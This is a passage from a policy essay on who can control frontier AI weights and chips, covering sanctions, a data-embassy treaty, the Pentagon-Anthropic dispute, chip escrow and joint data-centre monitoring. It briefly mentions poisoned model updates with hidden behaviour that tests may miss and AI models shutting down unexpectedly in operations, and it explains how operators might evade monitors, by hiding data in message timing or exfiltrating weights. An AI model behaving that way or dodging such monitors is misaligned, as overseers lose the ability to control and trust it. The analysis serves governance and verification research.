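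Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft did not deny that Khan had lost his account. It said it had been in contact with the court during the "disconnecting", Techzine reported. It later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the affair and asked for a correction. Microsoft's position, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, is that the court decided who had access.

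In both accounts, the prosecutor lost his mailbox while his colleagues kept theirs, but the accounts differ over who decided this. If the staff were right, Microsoft cut off a foreign official because its home government had sanctioned him. If Microsoft was right, the court disconnected its own prosecutor, presumably to protect its supplier or its service from the sanctions. The second version is arguably worse for custodians, since it would mean that the sanctions worked without anyone having to order Microsoft to act.

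The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source package, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. At the time, the US government was reportedly considering sanctions on the whole court.

The case shows that a government could sanction individuals at a custodian of weights instead of the institution itself. If it sanctioned the three or four officials who approve the release of a key, their banks and software suppliers might stop serving them within days.

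### A data embassy in Luxembourg

None of these arrangements put the asset beyond every government's reach. A treaty offers a different kind of protection, because the host state promises in advance not to use its powers over particular machines. Estonia made such an agreement with Luxembourg on 20 June 2017 to keep government data and systems there, in what is usually called a data embassy.

The text is in Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), a parliamentary document. It grants these protections:

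- *Premises*: no Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, which the agreement presumes in a fire or similar emergency. The premises are exempt from search, requisition and seizure for debts.
- *Equipment and licences*: they belong to Estonia and are immune from every form of legal process.
- *Data*: whatever Estonia stores there counts as Estonian state archives and is also exempt from search and seizure.
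- *Communications*: Estonia may use any encryption it likes, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the traffic.

Luxembourg must give Estonia's data centre the same protection as its own. But its government notes in its explanation of the agreement that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that individuals get no immunity. Under the agreement, a Luxembourg court could not have the servers searched, but it might be able to question a technician who lives nearby and knows the passwords. Estonia can reduce this risk by running the machines from Tallinn.

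Estonia wanted a specific agreement because it was unsure whether the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations covers servers. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Laura Kask, an Estonian legal adviser, as saying the country "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. In the same article, law professor Ian Walden called the enforceability of the Convention's rules "somewhat doubtful".

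That doubt applies to the new agreement too. If Luxembourg broke its word, Estonia could take it to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each country would have two months to appoint one, and those two would choose a third from neither country. If any appointment were still missing after three months, either side could ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make it. The tribunal's decision would be final and binding, but the tribunal couldn't force Luxembourg to comply. Luxembourg might even dispute the tribunal's authority, because the agreement is partly governed by EU law and the EU's treaties forbid member states to take disputes about those treaties to outside tribunals.

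Luxembourg's main reason to comply is probably its reputation. It is a small country that wants other states as customers, and Monaco opened a similar site there in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Those customers need to trust it, so the incentive is real, but it would be weaker if Luxembourg could gain a frontier model by not complying, or if a powerful ally were pressing it to ignore a breach.

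Arbitration is also too slow to protect weights, because a ruling a year after a theft would not get the copy back. For a stored backup, keeping the key in Tallinn or splitting it into threshold shares would do more to stop a thief than immunity would. Immunity is more useful against open, legal interference, such as a creditor's claim on the servers.

The agreement protects only what Estonia stores. A private developer could not claim this immunity for its weights unless a government held them on its behalf, and that government could then give the data centre any orders it chose. Luxembourg's promise also binds only Luxembourg, so the United States could still demand an American developer's own copy of the weights or forbid the developer to supply updates.

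Estonia or Luxembourg can end their agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it is unclear who that is, as might happen after an invasion, Luxembourg must guard them as it guards its own archives until a legal representative appears. This is a thoughtful provision for land registers and court records, but a model would be long out of date before the notice period ended.

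### Legal powers over weights

A government that wanted to obtain weights, or control where they went, could use several powers. The table describes them in general terms, with American law as the main example.

| Power | What a government could do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Order a developer or custodian to produce a copy | The recipient must have possession or control, and without the key it can produce only an unreadable file |
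| Export controls | Forbid a developer to send weights to a custodian abroad | They cannot bring back a copy that has already left |
| Sanctions | Forbid companies to deal with a foreign custodian or its staff | They cut off supplies and money but do not deliver the weights |
| Emergency production law | Make a company accept government orders and put them first | It is unclear whether this covers an order to drop safety conditions or retrain a model |
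| Seizure | Take the drives, the servers or the company | The asset must be within the government's territory, and American law requires legal authority and compensation |

The table omits the CLOUD Act, which concerns customers' data, because the Act may not cover weights that a developer keeps for itself. That gap would give developers little protection, because an ordinary American criminal subpoena can demand documents, data or other objects from anyone within the court's jurisdiction, whether or not they have anything to do with communications. The government would still need an investigation to which the weights were relevant, and the developer could object that the demand was unreasonable.

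Export controls are the power most likely to prevent custody abroad from starting. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the department announced that it would withdraw it. An administration can therefore create or remove such an obstacle within months, and a custodian in Geneva might receive one version of a model lawfully and find that the next one needs a licence.

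The United States has the firmest constitutional limit on outright seizure. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Congress could grant that power for AI, however, and many other countries' constitutions restrict seizure less.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president require companies to give priority to contracts needed for national defence. In February 2026 the US government threatened to use it against Anthropic.

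### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is the closest public test so far of whether a company that holds frontier weights can refuse its own government. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

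On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep out suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation would have treated it as a danger, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

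Anthropic refused. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act by the deadline. Instead, the president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, though he expected it to keep supplying his department for up to six months.

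Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so the case went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused one of the laws. She left the department free to choose another supplier. She also ruled that Anthropic had not shown that the president exceeded his constitutional powers. The department's Emil Michael insisted that Anthropic was still designated, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other law was indeed still in force.

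On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that second designation by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

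Anthropic refused and kept its two conditions. It told Judge Lin's court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A company with millions of other customers can survive that, but a small custodian with one client and a government licence probably could not.

The department did not ask for the weights and had little need to, because Claude already ran on systems belonging to the department or its contractors. The undisputed evidence was that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Anthropic also could not see what officers asked the model. Judge Lin called the limits on use "a purely contractual limit". In practice, a government that runs a copy on its own machines can do what it likes with that copy until it wants a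 newer one. This helps a country that wants a local copy as insurance against a cut-off, but it weakens any hope that a contract will restrain the government that holds the copy.

The government's argument changed during the case. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Once it was clear that the company could not do this, the government relied on the risk that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version. European governments have the same worry about updates from Microsoft and Google. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Judge Lin noted that the official record contained no explanation of why this would be inadequate. She was right about the record, but tests can miss deliberately hidden behaviour.

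The Washington ruling is more worrying for supporters of custody. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority about the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. An independent custodian with the power to stop a model would create that risk by design. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could presumably refuse to buy any model with such a custodian. The prospect of losing military contracts might be enough to make developers reject custody, without the Pentagon having to seize anything.

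### A request instead of an order

In December 2026 the government pressured AI companies less formally. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency about unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it.

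VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December announced no pause but said the companies had restricted access to their findings. The forum user interstice (2026), who reposted the article on LessWrong, highlighted its claim that the agency had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is accurate, the government has been influencing which models companies release, without issuing any public order.

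VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The request seems reasonable, given how much depends on encryption, and the companies may have agreed with it. But the legal defences a custodian might prepare, such as having no control over the data or being bound by foreign law, are all responses to an order. If the government only makes a request, a judge has nothing to review. The company can refuse, but it has to consider what happened to Anthropic earlier in the year.

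A custodian's rules could help a little by forbidding it to act without a written order and requiring it to publish, where the law allows, the number of requests it receives. Its directors would then have a reason to refuse an informal request from an official, and the public might learn that an official had made one. The rules would not help if the government approached the developer instead, because a developer can slow its own research or delay a release without asking the custodian.

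### Cases that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a contested order for weights protected by a trustee. Suppose an American court ordered a developer to produce weights for which an independent foreign trustee held the only key. The developer would deny having control, as Schwartz expected Microsoft to do in Germany, and an appeals court would have to decide whether it did. The government's response to the ruling would also matter. If it lost in court but got the weights anyway by threatening the trustee with sanctions, the ruling would have done little to protect them.

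A treaty immunity needs a similar test, in which the host government badly wants what is on the servers. Luxembourg has little reason to want Estonia's land registers, so years without a public dispute are weak evidence that the immunity would hold. The evidence would be stronger if Luxembourg's prosecutors believed that a data embassy held proof of a serious crime, and the government either kept them out or obeyed a tribunal that ruled against it.

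The silence of existing custodians is also weak evidence, since SWIFT answered American subpoenas for more than four years before the public found out.

Courts could also clarify whether the Defense Production Act lets the government force a developer to supply a model without the developer's conditions. No judge had to decide this, because the administration apparently dropped its threat within days. A ruling for the government would weaken any custody scheme based on contracts within the United States, while if it lost, it would be left with the powers it used against Anthropic, when it stopped buying from the company and discouraged others from doing so.

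## Does holding the chips give control that holding the weights does not?

Anthropic could not switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems because it had handed over the weights and did not control the machines. Whoever controlled the machines could have stopped the model by cutting the power. Some researchers would therefore put the chips under a third party's control or under joint supervision, whether or not anyone else holds the weights.

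### Heavy, costly and countable

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. Compute is easier to control than weights for the same reason. A model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive, but the eight-chip server that runs it weighs over 100 kilograms, costs several hundred thousand dollars and draws about ten kilowatts. Stealing the server leaves a gap in the rack, and the thief would need a second server to double the work the model can do.

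According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Because so few companies are involved, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed.

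Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, which left about 3.4 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house just 15% of all the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

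A custodian of chips also needs less access than a custodian of weights. It can stop every model running in its building without being able to read any of them, as long as the encryption holds.

### What a chip custodian cannot stop

Unless the developer has bound the weights to particular chips, a thief can run a stolen model on any suitable machine. The custodian of one data centre cannot prevent this, and a scheme that covered most data centres would still miss smuggled chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough for over 600 eight-chip servers.

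Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that limit could hold over a thousand servers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous work comes to need less compute, searches for hidden sites will fail before monitoring of known sites does. The compute needed is falling. Gomes cites figures showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Holding the chips therefore gives the most control over training new models and serving millions of users, and the least over someone with a stolen older model and a few servers.

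Remote use creates a different gap, because a company can rent chips abroad without moving any across a border. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap by requiring data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced American chips to get a licence before providing large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. A customer could run a trillion-weight model on 94 servers and still stay below it.

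The rule also depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires them to look for direct and indirect owners. A customer that rents through several intermediaries could be hard to identify, and a bill for computing time does not show how the customer used that time.

### Chips as a deposit

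In an escrow, an independent party holds an asset that the owner will lose if it breaks an agreement. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to a future in which the United States has far more powerful AI than its rivals, who fear that it will use the AI to threaten their survival and might therefore attack first. To reassure them, the United States could place a large number of AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise not to threaten its rivals' survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

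Patell and Guest call the mechanism speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today. They identify three difficulties.

If the United States recovered its deposit on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Chips largely avoid this problem because the United States can use them while leaving them in escrow indefinitely. But chips become less important as newer ones arrive. If the deposit starts as a fifth of American compute, the total doubles every year, and the United States sends no new chips, the deposit will be 2.5% of the total after three years. The agreement would therefore have to require regular deliveries. This could be an advantage, because a missed delivery would be a warning to rivals while the deposit was still large.

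If the deposited chips are worth $100 billion and the host has an even chance of destroying them after a breach, the expected loss is $50 billion. A government that expected to dominate all its rivals might willingly accept that loss. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the American economy grows. Chips should also keep their value better than money in a world transformed by AI, because AI runs on them. Even so, the United States would keep its weights and the rest of its chips at home, and it would be unlikely to send abroad any chips it could not do without. Escrow alone could not restrain a determined aggressor. It is more promising in a milder case that Patell and Guest also consider, where rivals are unsure whether the United States could or would threaten them and need only some reassurance.

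*Whether the owner could take the deposit back by force.* Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an American attack on a rival, so the United States would have to strike both places at once. That would be harder, but this defense depends on the host noticing in time and its staff carrying out the order. A destruction mechanism installed in advance, like the kill switches in MacAskill's plan, would act faster, but a false alarm could destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Destroying the chips is still better than letting the host keep them, because a host that could keep them would profit from declaring a breach.

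Putting chips in escrow also brings back the problem of guarding weights. To run its best models on those chips, the United States would have to decrypt the models in a building controlled by a state it had chosen for being independent. Researchers have broken the hardware protections designed for that situation. Using the site only for older models would reduce the risk to the weights, but losing the site would then matter less to the United States.

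### A data centre that rivals can watch

Under joint monitoring, the owner keeps its chips and lets another party check how it uses them. The proposals differ in detail, but a full system would work roughly as follows:

1. **Count the chips.** The operator declares what it has. Inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to detect any that leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments allowed the visits.
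2. **Close the boundary.** Inspectors check that every cable to the outside world passes through a monitored gateway and that nobody has hidden a transmitter in the building.
3. **Tap the traffic.** A device at the gateway calculates a short fingerprint of each message that enters or leaves. The inspectors receive the fingerprints, and the operator stores the messages.
4. **Choose a sample.** The inspectors pick fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the matching messages to a separate set of machines that both sides trust.
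5. **Repeat the work.** The trusted machines rerun the declared calculations and report whether the results match and comply with the rules. The inspectors never see the messages or the weights.
6. **Account for the remaining time.** Power meters and other sensors help to estimate how much computing the site did. The operator must show that the unexplained part is too small for a violation.

The last step is demanding. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 95% of them, the other 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running all month.

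*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway device for the third step. An operator could hide data in the timing of messages or in the technical fields that direct them, so the device evens out the timing and rewrites those fields. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers it uses, so neither can choose them. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light between two fibres, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so it can check that the device is not leaking the operator's secrets.

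Sampling keeps the fourth step manageable, as it does for a proof of retention. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of traffic volume.

Taps at the gateway do not directly prevent secret work inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results, and they leave finding hidden transmitters to others. Their method could reveal a theft of weights, but perhaps only after the copy had left. A limit on outgoing data would act sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a slow connection to everything else. If a group could send out only one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take almost 12 days, even with no other traffic. The slow connection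 would also make the group inefficient to use in a large training run spread over many sites.

### How soon monitoring could work

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their plan needs special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified data centre to analyse the evidence without exposing secrets.

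Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are hopeful too but stress how much is missing. They propose six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. The last three could start with little preparation, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew of a violation and how loyal they were. Violators could probably evade the technical layers until research had advanced substantially. The plan covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it would not detect a stolen model on a single server.

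Those estimates seem reasonable if governments make the effort, but the five years have hardly begun. In the meantime, inspectors could do part of the job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If inspectors could not resolve a doubt, the last resort would be to shut the site down. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. But an operator that had broken the rules might refuse, so the inspectors or the host would need access to the switch.

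### American chips in Abu Dhabi

The closest existing case to chips held abroad is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the U.S. and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the campus the largest such deployment outside the United States. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project. Under the plan announced that month, G42 would build the $30 billion first phase, Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

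The first phase is planned to have a capacity of one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about 1,000 H100 chips per megawatt, those 200 megawatts could power the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, and the whole phase could power the equivalent of a million.

This arrangement divides control without a neutral custodian. The American operators can withdraw their software and staff, and the US government can order them to do so or block new chips. The Emirati side has the land and the police and could seize the machines, which would give it a large stock of chips but no replacements as they aged. The United States has already used the supply of chips as leverage. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center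 plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The export conditions became much looser in 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department had let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the rules that replaced such case-by-case licences for approved buyers on 10 July:

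| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud business | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | Licence or individual approval needed |

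G42 and Core42 must become American companies by that date or apply to keep their approval. The US government apparently wants legal authority over the company that holds the chips, much as Congress wanted TikTok's American business out of ByteDance's control. If G42 became an American company, an American court could order it to act, but Emirati police could still enter its buildings.

The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the change as thanks for Emirati help in the war with Iran. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, links it to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Washington can withdraw a political favour when its interests change, so Abu Dhabi cannot rely on the present terms for the life of a data centre.

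The published rules cover weights in much less detail than chips. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule formally removed the export category for model weights, which the previous rule had created and the department had never enforced. An American developer that stores its weights in Abu Dhabi therefore no longer faces a licensing rule written specifically for them. More general export rules may still apply, and contracts or confidential agreements between the two governments could impose limits. Chips sent to the same data center remain under detailed control, perhaps because customs officers can stop physical shipments more easily than file transfers.

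Stargate UAE differs from Patell and Guest's escrow because its host is an American ally that depends on the United States for more chips and has no agreed right to seize or destroy the machines if Washington breaks a promise to a third country. The project shows that American companies will put very large numbers of chips under another government's physical control, but it gives little evidence that the United States would let a country friendly to a rival hold them as a deposit.

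### Missiles and drones

The war showed that data centres can come under military attack, a risk that no contract or export licence covers. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

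The Straits Times says officials are now likely to spread the rest of the campus across the country. They are also considering air defences, underground buildings and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The first phase should continue with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final decision.

Spreading the chips across several sites makes it harder to destroy them all at once, but the sites are harder to watch than a single campus with one boundary. Each new site needs its own guards, and under a monitoring agreement it would also need its own inspectors and taps.

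Physical attack is a particular problem for escrow. If a third country destroyed the chips, the United States would lose its deposit without having broken any promise, and the deposit could no longer restrain it. An enemy of the host might even attack to remove that restraint. A developer can send another copy of the weights to a new site within hours, whereas replacing a large data centre takes months or years. But a local copy kept as insurance against a cut-off would be of little use if a strike destroyed the country's only large data centre.

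### A joint test

Some monitoring technology is already in trials. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo says it is combining network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo is an engineering company that builds such systems, so it has an interest in their success. The same article describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures and successes, which makes the testbed better evidence than a demonstration by the builders.

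Neither project has yet put two rival governments on opposite sides. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. An AI equivalent could be a site in a third country with a few thousand chips, where American and Chinese teams each installed equipment and inspected the other's. Each team would have months to try to run secret work, steal the other's data through the monitoring equipment, and smuggle out a dummy file as large as a frontier model. The host would also have to cut the power without warning while the operator tried to keep its machines running.

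If well-funded teams repeatedly failed to steal the dummy file, a developer would have much better grounds for running its real weights in a building it did not control. If the teams succeeded, governments would know that chips abroad could safely run only models whose theft they could tolerate. The experiment could not show whether a host would destroy a powerful country's chips during a crisis, because the host would know nobody would retaliate for a test.
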